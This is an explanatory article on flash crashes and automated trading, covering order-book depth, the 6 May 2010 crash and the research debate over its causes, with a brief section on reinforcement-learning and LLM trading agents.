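# Flash crashes and automated trading systems that fail under market stress

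## Automated markets and what a flash crash is

A flash crash is a fast, deep fall in a market price that no news about value explains and that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known case happened on 6 May 2010, when American shares briefly lost close to a trillion dollars in value. Computer programs do much of the buying and selling on modern exchanges, and many react to a price change within fractions of a second. Their reactions also move prices, so a program can deepen the fall it is responding to. How much it deepens the fall depends heavily on how many buyers are bidding near the current price when it sells.

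### The order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each share or contract, which lists standing offers to buy and sell with their prices and quantities. The best bid is the highest price a buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price a seller offers. A trader who wants to sell immediately sends a market order. The exchange matches it with the best bid, then with the next highest bid when that runs out, and so on until the whole order is sold. Depth is the quantity available to buy or sell near the current price. Price impact is how far the price moves for each unit bought or sold.

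In a hypothetical example, a fund sends a market order to sell 2,000 shares of a stock whose best bid is $100.00. The table shows how the order fills against the buy orders in the book, first at normal depth and then with a tenth as many shares bid for at every price.

| Bid price | Shares wanted (normal depth) | Fund sells | Shares wanted (a tenth of normal) | Fund sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
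| $99.95 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| $99.90 | 3,000 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| $99.50 | 4,000 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| $99.00 | 5,000 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| $98.00 | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |

The price falls five cents to $99.95 at normal depth, and two dollars to $98.00 in the thin book. A tenfold drop in depth makes the fall forty times larger because the bids in this book are spaced further apart the further they are from the best price. The fund also receives a lower average price, about $99.13 a share compared with just under $99.98.

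A real order book changes during a large sale. In an ordinary market, new bids arrive within moments and the price drifts back up. Under stress, new bids may not arrive. Traders who post bids see the price falling and cannot tell whether the seller knows something bad, so they have good reason to cancel their bids before finding out. Depth therefore tends to disappear when sellers need it most.

### The programs that trade

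A pension fund that sold 500,000 shares all at once would drive down its own price. Instead, it uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them over time. Some of these programs follow a schedule. Others follow trading volume and sell, say, one share for every ten that change hands. Normally this gets the fund a better price and avoids a shock to the rest of the market. But in a panic, trading volume can be high even when the market has little depth, meaning that few standing bids remain. A program that follows only volume will then sell faster.

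Much of the depth in an order book comes from market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. A market maker that bids $100.00 and asks $100.02 makes two cents on each share it buys and sells at those prices. Other traders can then deal at any moment without waiting for someone to take the other side. The market maker's risk is that the price moves against it between the two trades. If it has just bought 5,000 shares and the price keeps falling, it loses money on all of them, so its program lowers its bids, makes them smaller or withdraws them. Each of these steps is sensible for the firm but reduces the depth of the book.

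High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions briefly. Many make markets, while others look for offers that are a few milliseconds out of date and trade against them before the owner can cancel. In calm conditions, competition among fast market makers helps to keep the gap between bid and ask small. But a firm that wants to hold positions only briefly can't absorb a large sale for long before it must sell the shares to somebody else.

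Arbitrageurs trade on price differences between assets that should cost the same. For example, the E-mini is an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and some funds hold the shares in that index. If the E-mini drops and such a fund does not, an arbitrageur's program buys the E-mini and sells the fund, or the shares themselves, until the prices line up again. This keeps related markets consistent with each other, but it also spreads selling from the market where it began to markets that were otherwise unaffected.

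### Learned rules and language models

People can write the rules for all of these programs by hand. A rule that turns what a trading system observes into orders is called a policy, whether a person wrote it or a machine learned it.

A reinforcement-learning trader finds its policy by trial and error. At each step the program observes a situation (recent prices, the order book, its own holdings), takes an action such as selling 100 shares, and receives a reward, typically the profit or loss over that step. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a score Q for every pair of situation and action, and corrects the score after each step:

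Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward and s′ the situation that follows. α sets how far a single experience shifts the score, γ sets how much later rewards count, and the "max" term is the best score available in the next situation. After training, the program picks the action with the highest score. That score reflects only what happened in training, and *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, shows how this can go wrong. Its simulated investors hold shares in a fund and choose between cashing out, for a small but certain return, and staying in, at the risk of getting nothing. Each default during training lowered the score for staying, until every Q-learning investor cashed out even when economic conditions were strong and gave no reason to. This is called the hot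 stove effect, after a learner who is burned once, avoids the stove from then on and so never finds out that it is usually cold.

An LLM trading agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, decides what to buy or sell. Software around the model collects prices, headlines and the account's holdings, and puts them in a prompt with written instructions. The model outputs text, such as a decision to sell half of a position, which the software turns into an order, and the process repeats. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes recent designs as dividing the work among agents in the roles of analyst, researcher, manager and trader. Some agents only search for predictive signals and leave the trading to others. Unlike in Q-learning, a losing trade does not by itself change the policy, because the decision comes from the prompt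 and from patterns the model learned in training. In the simulated fund of Anand and colleagues, the language models never cashed out when conditions were strong. When conditions were middling, copies of the same model with the same instructions acted differently because they produced different predictions of what the other investors would do.

### Flash crashes and falls that news explains

In a flash crash, a price falls very quickly and then recovers most of the loss without any new information. This suggests that the low price came from a temporary shortage of buyers and had little to do with value. An ordinary fall can be just as fast. When a company reports poor earnings, for example, its share price can drop 15% in seconds and stay there, because buyers have changed their minds about what the company is worth.

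It can be hard to tell a flash crash from a fall caused by news. In October 2016 the British pound lost more than 6% against the dollar in two minutes and regained much of that in the next few. But it finished the day lower, at a time when traders were worried about the terms of Britain's exit from the European Union, so part of the fall may have been a response to news. False news makes the distinction harder still. Wang and Saxena cite the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000. The company's underlying value had not changed, but the sellers believed the release. A deeper order book might have slowed that fall, but the first remedy for false news is to check the source.

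### Why a good record in calm markets proves little

A stop-loss is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. In the invented share example, one trading firm might have a stop-loss to sell 2,000 shares if the price drops to $99.00. An unrelated fund then sells its 2,000 shares, as in the table. At normal depth, the price dips to $99.95 and the stop-loss isn't triggered. In the thin book, the fund's order pushes the price past $99.00 to $98.00, which triggers the stop-loss. Another 2,000 shares then go up for sale, but bids for only 500 shares remain at $98.00. The other 1,500 shares have to be sold at lower prices, which may trigger another trader's stop-loss.

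The rule is the same in both cases, and only the market's depth differs. A firm that had run this rule for five years in deep markets would have an excellent record, because even on days when real news triggered the stop-loss, its sale would have cost only a few cents. A rule that is dangerous in a thin market can leave exactly the same record in a deep one as a rule that is safe in both, so more calm years do not help to tell them apart.

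Real records include some stress, since markets thin out at night and around holidays, and a long history contains some small shocks. These episodes are worth studying, but they are few and mostly mild. The record also covers the system only at the size it had then. A program's results trading 200 shares at a time are weak evidence of how it would perform trading 2,000. One account's record is also weak evidence of how a hundred accounts running the same rule would perform, since their sales add up to one large order in the order book.

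### How much trading is automated in 2026

Estimates of how much trading is automated across whole markets measure different things. High-frequency trading makes up just over half of share trading in the United States and 24% to 43% in Europe, according to WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, but the article is undated, so these figures can't be taken as figures for 2026. Anand and colleagues, citing a 2025 work by Foucault and others, attribute 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets to algorithmic trading "based on machine learning". There is some reason to doubt that wording, because the range is close to what people have long quoted for algorithmic trading of every kind. An execution algorithm that uses a fitted forecast of volume might also count as machine learning, even though a person wrote the rule that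 sends the orders.

Survey figures are narrower and easier to interpret. Coalition Greenwich, a research firm that surveys trading desks, reports that share traders at asset managers and similar investors send nearly 40% of their order flow through algorithms. It also reports that 36% of desks, up four percentage points from a year earlier, use an "algo wheel", which distributes orders among competing algorithms.

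Trading firms have little reason to publish how many of these orders come from a reinforcement-learning policy or a language model, so the number is much less certain. The best available indication is a supervisor's judgement. Breeden (2026) discussed the prospect of AI agents that devise and carry out trading strategies in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave in June as the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. She said the evidence suggests that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited in a news report carried by Euronext, found that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out chains of actions by itself. That figure counts firms that use it for any purpose, so it doesn't measure a share of trading.

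Retail accounts are the only part of the market with a count of AI agents in use. In May 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood began to let customers connect their own AI agents to dedicated accounts. An agent can trade with the money in its account without a human approving each transaction, according to The Information, and customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July. Robinhood (2026) reported over 150,000 customers with agentic accounts by 29 September. Their agents used the company's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. These uses include requests for data, and the number of trades among them is unknown. The company also announced agents inside its own app, which need manual approval for each trade by default, though customers can switch this off.

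Robinhood's agentic accounts hold little of its customers' money. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language text of the company's October earnings call, puts their assets at more than $250 million. Some other numbers in that text contradict each other, so this one is best treated as unconfirmed. Robinhood's monthly data (2026) show 28.7 million funded customers and $395.9 billion in assets at the end of September. If the $250 million figure is right, about half a percent of customers have agentic accounts, which hold about 0.06% of the assets, or roughly $1,700 each.

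That much money will not move the S&P 500. Wang and Saxena are more concerned with thinly traded shares, where an attacker who took over a small fraction of these accounts could set off a crash on purpose. In the invented order book, a 2,000-share sell order took two dollars off the price. About 120 accounts of average size would match that order if they all sold the same $100 share at once.

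## What happened on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of Thursday 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes, then recovered most of the loss by 3:00 p.m. New York time. Staff from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, examined the trading records and interviewed the firms involved. They published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, in September 2010. Researchers have since disputed the report's explanation of the crash much more than its timeline.

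### A falling market with fewer buyers

Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told a Senate committee that traders were worried that day about Greece's finances, the British election and an upcoming report on American jobs. By 2:00 p.m. the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down 161 points, or about 1.5%, which was a poor but unremarkable performance.

The table shows falls from the previous day's close, taken from slides that the SEC (2010) prepared later that month using initial data. SPY is an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a fund whose shares trade on an exchange. It holds shares in the companies in the S&P 500.

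| | 2:00 p.m. | 2:40 p.m. | 2:45–2:47 p.m. | 3:00 p.m. | 4:00 p.m. (close) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini | −1.78% | −4.43% | −9.18% | −5.12% | −3.48% |
| S&P 500 index | −1.78% | −4.35% | −8.58% | −4.90% | −3.30% |
| SPY | −1.81% | −4.45% | −10.12% | −5.05% | −3.37% |
| Dow Jones index | −1.51% | −3.91% | −9.16% | −5.00% | −3.26% |

Buyers were also withdrawing before the large sale began. Bids in the E-mini's order book fell from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the joint report.

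### An order to sell 75,000 contracts

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It owned a large portfolio of shares and wanted protection against a further fall in the market. Selling futures offered this because the seller gains when the index drops. The press soon identified the company as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company denied that its trades had been disruptive.

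The company used an execution algorithm that, according to the CFTC and SEC, targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time". If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next would be 2,700. If volume then tripled, so would the target. The algorithm had no minimum price and no minimum time over which to spread the order.

The same company had sold at least as many contracts in a single day once in the previous 12 months. On that occasion its traders entered some orders by hand and used several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole order took about 20 minutes, roughly 15 times the earlier pace, in a market already short of buyers.

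### Fast traders buy, then resell

High-frequency traders and other short-term dealers probably bought the first contracts the program sold. Some longer-term investors also bought, as did arbitrageurs, who sold SPY or the underlying shares at the same time. The high-frequency traders built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, which was close to their limit. As a group, they rarely held more than three or four thousand, about a twentieth of what the program had to sell.

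So they began to sell as well. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 contracts at whatever prices buyers were bidding, while the program kept selling. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes, and the arbitrageurs' sales pushed SPY down by about the same amount.

The high-frequency traders then had too few other buyers to sell to, so they bought and resold the same contracts among themselves, which the joint report compares to a game of hot potato. In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all E-mini trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holding.

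Trading volume was very high, but by 2:45:28 the E-mini's order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $58 million, which was less than 1% of the morning's depth. The price had dropped another 1.7% in the previous 15 seconds, to the day's low of 1,056 index points. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, reports the same low in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010).

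The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, at an average of 2,700 a minute. At that rate, it alone could have used up every remaining bid in under 25 seconds. Over the same 13 minutes, investors reducing their holdings, including the one using this program, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while investors adding to theirs bought only about 50,000.

### The volume rule as a feedback loop

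The program sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price, so a falling price could not directly make it sell more. But its own sales created volume. When it sold a contract to a high-frequency trader, who resold it to a second, who resold it to a third, the market recorded two further trades. The program counted those trades as volume and sold an additional amount equal to 9% of them.

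Suppose that each contract the program sells gives rise to k contracts of trading by other people in the next minute. When the program next sets its pace, it sells 0.09 × k contracts more for each one it sold before. Those extra sales cause more trading in turn, and so on:

extra sales in the next round = 0.09 × k × extra sales in this round

The following table uses hypothetical figures. It starts with 1,000 contracts sold by the program and shows the extra sales the program makes as a result.

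| | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Round 1 | 270 | 900 | 1,080 |
| Round 2 | 73 | 810 | 1,166 |
| Round 3 | 20 | 729 | 1,260 |
| Total over all rounds | 1,370 | 10,000 | no limit |

At k = 3 the loop dies out quickly and adds 37% to the program's selling. At k = 10 it still dies out, but only after multiplying the selling by ten. Above k = 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11, each round is larger than the last and the selling grows by itself until the order is complete. The order on 6 May was for 75,000 contracts, so the program could not sell more than that.

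Nobody has measured k for that afternoon, and doing so would be very hard because the records do not show which trades would have happened without the program. But the rule gives some idea of which values are plausible. If the program sells 9% of the volume, its sales would have to cause 90% of all trading in the E-mini for k to stay at 10, and 27% for k to stay at 3. Thousands of other accounts were trading that afternoon for their own reasons, so k could hardly have stayed near 10 for long, although it might have reached that level in short bursts.

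The loop speeds up the selling, but how far the price falls depends on the depth of the order book. A thousand extra contracts, worth about $55 million, equaled less than 1% of the bids in the book in the early morning and nearly all of them at 2:45:28.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 p.m., CME's Stop Logic, an automatic control designed to prevent chains of stop-loss selling, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to the CFTC and SEC staffs' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), if the latest trade would trigger stop-loss orders that would move the price beyond a fixed range, the control pauses the market before those orders execute. For the E-mini, the range was six index points in either direction, or about 0.6% of the price at that moment. Stop Logic had already paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in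 autumn 2008.

During a pause like this, traders can enter and cancel orders but the exchange does not match them. Some of the selling pressure eased during the five seconds, and more bids came in. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise, and SPY followed. Five seconds is too short for most people to read a screen, decide and type an order, so programs probably supplied many of the new bids.

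The mutual fund's program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in roughly six minutes, finishing at about 2:51. It sold at more than twice its average pace before the pause, as the rule would be expected to do with volume so high, yet the price was climbing. Buyers had returned, so the market could absorb faster selling than it had failed to absorb minutes earlier. This shows that the speed of the selling was not enough by itself to push the price down.

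### The fall spreads to shares and funds

Many individual shares and ETFs kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Large trading firms told the regulators' staffs that their systems had stopped automatically at around 2:45 because price moves had exceeded preset thresholds. Firms set these thresholds because a very large move may mean that the data are wrong, and a program that trades on wrong prices can quickly lose a lot of money.

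Once the systems had stopped, staff had to decide whether to restart them. They checked whether the prices were real, how much their firm had lost, and whether its computers could cope with the number of orders. They also had to consider whether the exchanges would later cancel trades at extreme prices. A market maker that bought a share at $5 and sold it at $30 might find that the exchange had cancelled only the purchase, leaving it owing a share it did not have. Some staff feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

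Some firms came back with lower bids or smaller quantities, and others stayed out. A few traded by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only a small number of shares. Meanwhile, dealers who normally fill small investors' sell orders with their own money began sending most of them to the exchanges instead. Falling prices also triggered small investors' stop-loss orders, which became market orders to sell at any price.

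Differences between exchanges may have made this worse. When a share moved too quickly, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) switched it to a slower mode to give more buyers time to arrive. Other exchanges trading the same share did not slow down, so sellers in a hurry could trade there instead. CME Group noted that shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture all entered the slow mode in New York and kept falling elsewhere. According to the preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC, some market participants thought the slow mode had reduced bids for these shares, while others thought it had gathered bids that absorbed some of the selling.

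The most extreme prices came from placeholders called stub quotes. The rules required market makers to always keep both a bid and an offer in the book. A market maker who did not want to trade could comply by bidding one cent and asking $100,000, assuming no order would ever reach those prices. When the real bids were gone, the one-cent bid was the best in the book, and a market order to sell executed at that price. Accenture shares, which had been trading at around $40, sold for one cent. A few market orders to buy reached the stub offers in the same way, and some shares traded at $100,000.

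Many of these trades were short sales, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later. Among the stub-quote trades that the exchanges later cancelled, short sales made up about 70% between 2:45 and 2:50 and about 90% in the next five minutes.

ETFs were hit hardest, accounting for about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more. A market maker values an ETF using the prices of the shares in the fund, and limits its risk by trading those shares. The regulators' staffs listed the difficulty of doing this when prices look unreliable and other dealers have stopped quoting as one possible reason for the falls. ETFs that held bonds mostly escaped them, which fits with the trouble having come from the share market.

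Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. investors made about 7.1 million trades in shares and ETFs, worth $56.7 billion. Over 20,000 of these trades (about 0.3%), in more than 300 securities, were at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. About 86% of securities never fell 10% below their 2:40 price. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade that was at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. An investor whose stop-loss order had sold at half the 2:40 price therefore had to accept the loss.

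### Which systems malfunctioned

According to the regulators, hardly any of the automated systems malfunctioned. In May, the regulators' staffs had found no evidence that a mistyped order or computer hacking set off the crash, though they could not yet rule these out. The large sale was intentional, and its program followed its instructions and accounted for an average of 9% of trading volume while it ran. High-frequency traders kept their holdings within their usual limits. Automatic pauses inside trading firms stopped those firms from dealing at prices they could not trust, and the stub quotes technically complied with the market-making rule.

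The clearest sign of a technical fault was at NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange where almost all ETFs had their main listing. Shortly before 2:40, two other exchanges stopped sending it orders, as a rule allows when an exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. In May, the CFTC and SEC named this as one possible reason bids were so scarce, particularly for ETFs.

In *Crash Cart*, his statement on the joint report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". However, the CFTC and SEC did single out one design choice as a lesson. They said that an automated sale of this size can cause extreme price moves in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores price. Testing whether the program followed its instructions would not have found this problem, because the instructions contained no price limit. For its earlier sale, the company had used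 algorithms that took price into account, and it could have used them again.

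## Testing rival explanations of the 2010 crash

Nobody can rerun 6 May 2010 without the 75,000-contract sale or another suspected cause. Several possible causes were present at once, and outside analysts have never seen the code of the programs that traded that day, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin point out in *The Flash Crash* (2016). Investigators have therefore had to use indirect tests. They compare traders' behaviour during the crash with their behaviour on earlier days, check which of two changes came first, and look for other days when a supposed cause was present but no crash followed.

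A cause, in the strict sense, is something without which the crash would not have happened. An amplifier is something that made the crash deeper, and a symptom is something that appeared alongside it without affecting the price. The surge in trading volume that afternoon could have been any of these.

### A large sale and few traders able to hold it

The CFTC and SEC attributed the crash to a large automated sale that met too few buyers. Their explanation drew partly on early work by four economists with access to confidential trading records, so the joint report and the economists' study do not independently confirm each other. The published version of the study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* (2017), examines E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May. Its data include the accounts on both sides of each trade, the time to the nearest second, and which side traded against a standing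 order.

The E-mini has no official market makers, so the economists sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, ended those days with a net position averaging no more than 5% of its volume, and stayed close to that position throughout the day. The economists labelled the 16 busiest intermediaries high-frequency traders and the others, about 190 a day, market makers. Accounts whose net purchases or sales were at least 15% of their volume were labelled fundamental buyers or sellers. Most of the remaining trading came from "opportunistic" accounts, including arbitrageurs, which held larger positions for longer. The economists chose the intermediaries based on the earlier days, so an account that behaved quite differently on 6 May still counted as one.

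High-frequency traders kept to their usual limit of about 4,000 contracts on all four days, and market makers never held more than 1,500. While the E-mini was falling on 6 May, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, about six times what the two groups of intermediaries could have held at those limits. Opportunistic traders bought most of the difference, probably while selling shares.

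Market makers may have good reason to set limits this low. Because being ready to trade all day costs money, a model by Huang and Wang, cited in the study, predicts that they will keep too little capacity to absorb a rare, very large sale. When such a sale occurs, the price has to fall until reluctant buyers think the risk is worth taking.

The market-data company Nanex objected that the mutual fund's program never sold into standing bids. If the program had only posted offers and waited for buyers, it would have put much less pressure on the price. Kirilenko and colleagues report that two finance researchers, Menkveld and Yueshen, obtained the fund's trading data and found that half its sell orders were market orders and half were limit orders, which trade only at a set price or better. So at least half the orders sold directly into standing bids. The explanation is still incomplete, because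 the program had already been selling for about nine minutes when the steepest part of the fall began.

### Why unchanged trading can deepen a fall

Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether intermediaries traded differently once prices began to fall. For each second, they related the change in a group's holdings to its earlier holdings and to recent price changes:

Δy(t) = α + φ Δy(t−1) + δ y(t−1) + Σ β(i) Δp(t−i) + error, for i = 0 to 20

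Here y is the number of contracts the group holds and Δp is the price change in ticks, the E-mini's smallest price steps (0.25 index points). The β values describe how the group usually buys or sells when the price has changed in the current second or any of the previous 20. The economists then let every coefficient take a different value during the fall. Among the high-frequency traders' coefficients, only the one for the price change four seconds earlier differed significantly. A joint test found no clear change in the high-frequency traders' pattern, but it found a clear change in the market makers'.

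The fall lasted 808 seconds, a short sample for estimating 24 coefficients. The estimates could have missed a moderate change in the fast traders' habits, although the sample was long enough to reveal a change among market makers.

But the fast traders could have deepened the fall just by trading as they usually did. The table shows how they traded around price drops on the three days before the crash.

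| High-frequency traders' share of | All trading at the best bid | Last 100 contracts before the bid drops | First 100 contracts at the new bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling into standing bids | 34% | 55% | 15% |
| Buying through standing bids | 34% | 27% | 38% |

High-frequency traders tended to sell to the last buyers at the old price and then bid at the new, lower one. This fits quote sniping, the practice of trading against out-of-date bids and offers. The pattern on 6 May was similar.

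During the four days, an average of about 500 contracts stood at the best bid or ask. Suppose, for simplicity, that fast traders always sell the last 100 contracts at each price. If buyers are bidding for 500, other people must sell 400 before the fast traders sell. If buyers are bidding for only 120, other people need to sell only 20. The fast traders follow the same rule in both cases, but they account for a fifth of the selling that moves the price in the first and five-sixths in the second. A fixed limit on holdings can have a similar effect, since traders who reach it turn from buyers into sellers.

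The economists' wording became more cautious with each version. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), in a draft of the same paper, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In a 2014 revision, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders had contributed by taking the last contracts at the best bids ahead of slower traders. The 2017 version emphasizes that their trading pattern did not change, and it draws no causal conclusion from the regressions because prices and holdings affect each other. All three versions are consistent with the view that fast traders may have amplified the fall, but none measures how much of it this amplification explains.

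### Broken links between markets

A failure of arbitrage might explain why the fall became so steep. Without arbitrageurs to link the E-mini with SPY and the underlying shares, a seller has to rely on whoever is bidding for the E-mini itself. Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that this happened on 6 May, in an article also called *The Flash Crash*.

Menkveld and Yueshen's main evidence is that prices on different exchanges moved apart before they plunged. Menkveld reports in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that the gaps became unusually large seconds before the crash, both between the E-mini and SPY and in the 31 hardest-hit shares of the S&P 500. 3M's price on the BATS exchange, for example, diverged from its price on other exchanges just before the steepest drop. Yueshen adds in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares in which arbitrage failed first were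 the first to crash.

At the widest point, the lowest offer in the E-mini was more than 1% below the highest bid for SPY. An arbitrageur could in principle have bought the E-mini, sold SPY and kept the difference. Such a gap normally closes almost immediately, so its size is good evidence that arbitrageurs had withdrawn or did not trust the prices. The mutual fund sold most of its contracts after arbitrage had broken down, and the researchers estimate that trading at such prices cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the value of its order.

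This evidence shows more about the cost of the failure than about its cause. The price gaps opened before the steepest drop, but the market had already been falling for several minutes. When prices move that fast, quotes on different exchanges can diverge simply because some update later than others. Arbitrageurs may also have withdrawn because the crash was under way. The abstract of *The Flash Crash* calls the evidence "suggestive", which seems fair.

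It is also unclear how useful the gaps would be as a warning. Menkveld describes a lead of seconds, whereas Yueshen's article for INSEAD Knowledge raises the possibility of three to ten minutes. A program could act on a few seconds' notice, but a person deciding whether to stop a large sale could do little with it.

Madhavan (2012) studied a related possibility, that splitting trading in each security among many venues had made markets fragile. A summary by the CFA Institute reports that his measures of fragmentation help to explain the extreme price moves. Among ETFs, those that fell to stub quotes had relatively fragmented trading. But ETF trading as a whole was less fragmented than trading in other shares, and ETFs were hit hardest. Madhavan attributes this to unreliable share prices, which made the funds hard to value, as the regulators' staffs had suggested. Fragmentation may explain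 much of the damage in shares and ETFs. But the crash began in the E-mini, which trades on a single exchange, so fragmentation can explain the first fall only through the weakened link with SPY.

### Fear of informed sellers

Market makers may also have withdrawn because they suspected that the sellers had better information. Researchers call order flow toxic when it exposes market makers to losses against better-informed traders. In *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) argue that toxicity rose in the hours and days before the crash, and that the crash might not have happened if market makers had stayed in the market.

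To measure toxicity they use VPIN, short for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. The calculation divides trading into buckets of equal volume. In each bucket it compares B, the number of contracts traded because a buyer wanted to trade immediately, with S, the number traded because a seller did. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent buckets:

VPIN = (1/L) × Σ |B − S| / V, summed over the last L buckets

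For the E-mini, V is 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's volume, and L is 50. A reading of 0 means that buying and selling were balanced in every bucket, and a reading of 1 means that every bucket was all buying or all selling. VPIN uses lopsided trading as a sign that some traders have better information, but it doesn't directly measure what any trader knows.

The creators of VPIN said the measure was in the top 10% of its past values by 11:55 a.m. on 6 May and reached the highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the mutual fund began to sell. Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, could not reproduce that record. In their data, VPIN reached its record high after the crash. Just before the crash it was about 0.53, a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or about once a month.

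Their more basic objection is to how the original version classifies trades as buys or sells. It counts all the volume in a minute as buying if the price has risen since the minute before, or as selling if the price has fallen. When trading speeds up, a bucket contains fewer minutes, so buys and sells have fewer chances to offset each other. Andersen and Bondarenko illustrate this with one sequence of trades totaling 1,000 contracts. Only the speed of trading differs between the rows of the table.

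| Trading speed | One-minute groups in the bucket | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 0 |
| 2 times normal | 3 | 0.40 |
| 3 times normal | 2 | 0 |
| 4 times normal | 2 | 0.60 |
| 5 times normal | 2 | 0.80 |
| 6 times normal | 1 | 1.00 |

The same trades can give any result from perfect balance to complete imbalance, depending on how they are grouped. If a coin toss decided whether each one-minute group counted as buying or selling, the expected imbalance would be about 0.25 with ten equal groups, 0.5 with two and 1 with one. VPIN measures imbalance over a fixed volume of trades, so heavy trading leaves fewer one-minute groups in each calculation. A high VPIN on a frantic afternoon may therefore show only that people were trading a lot.

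Andersen and Bondarenko then grouped trades by a fixed number of contracts instead of by the minute, which removes this effect. The revised measure still rose before the crash, but not to an extreme level. Over the whole sample, high readings were associated with lower volatility, the opposite of what a crash warning should show.

VPIN's creators had meanwhile changed the calculation. In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012), they introduced a method that divides volume into buying and selling according to how far the price moved. In a later reply, also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), they wrote that the critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate" and that independent research supported VPIN.

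Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, answer that they had tested the newer version too. Just before the crash, it was at a level it had exceeded on 49 earlier days. They accept that VPIN is correlated with later volatility, but some correlation is expected because the newer version is calculated from price changes, and large price changes tend to follow large ones. To be useful, it would have to predict volatility better than recent volatility alone does, and they found that it did not. A simple comparison of the VIX, an index of expected volatility based on option prices, with its average over the previous month gave a stronger warning. At 2:00 p.m. this measure was near the 99th percentile of its past values, while the newer VPIN was at about the 80th.

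The critics have the better case on VPIN as a warning, because its defenders reject the comparison that would show whether it adds anything. Fear of informed sellers may still have contributed to the crash. Market makers in the E-mini changed their trading pattern, and some firms' staff later told regulators they had feared a catastrophe that was not yet public. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that E-mini market makers kept the contracts they had bought early in the price decline until after the five-second pause. Traders convinced that the sellers knew something would probably have sold sooner.

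### Deceptive orders

Five years after the crash, the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to it by spoofing. A spoofer places orders without intending to trade, to give others a false impression of supply or demand. The authorities alleged that Sarao repeatedly placed large offers to sell the E-mini at prices above the market, where nobody was likely to buy.

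The exchange shows traders the order quantities at ten price levels on each side of the book. A program that uses all ten could treat a mass of sell offers as a sign of falling prices, and lower or cancel its bids. The government's experts found that large imbalances far from the best price had a significant effect on later prices. Aldrich and colleagues confirm that sell offers far from the market price built up heavily in the hour before the crash, as one would expect if the allegation were true.

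The researchers doubt that Sarao's offers mattered much. They tested whether imbalances that deep in the order book predicted the next price moves on a sample of days and found little or no relationship, and the few significant effects were tiny. The test's main weakness is that an average effect on other days may understate the effect in a market already short of buyers. The researchers acknowledge that if some programs were watching for deep imbalances, nobody can now rule out that Sarao's offers helped drive slower traders away. They also argue that even if the crash would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

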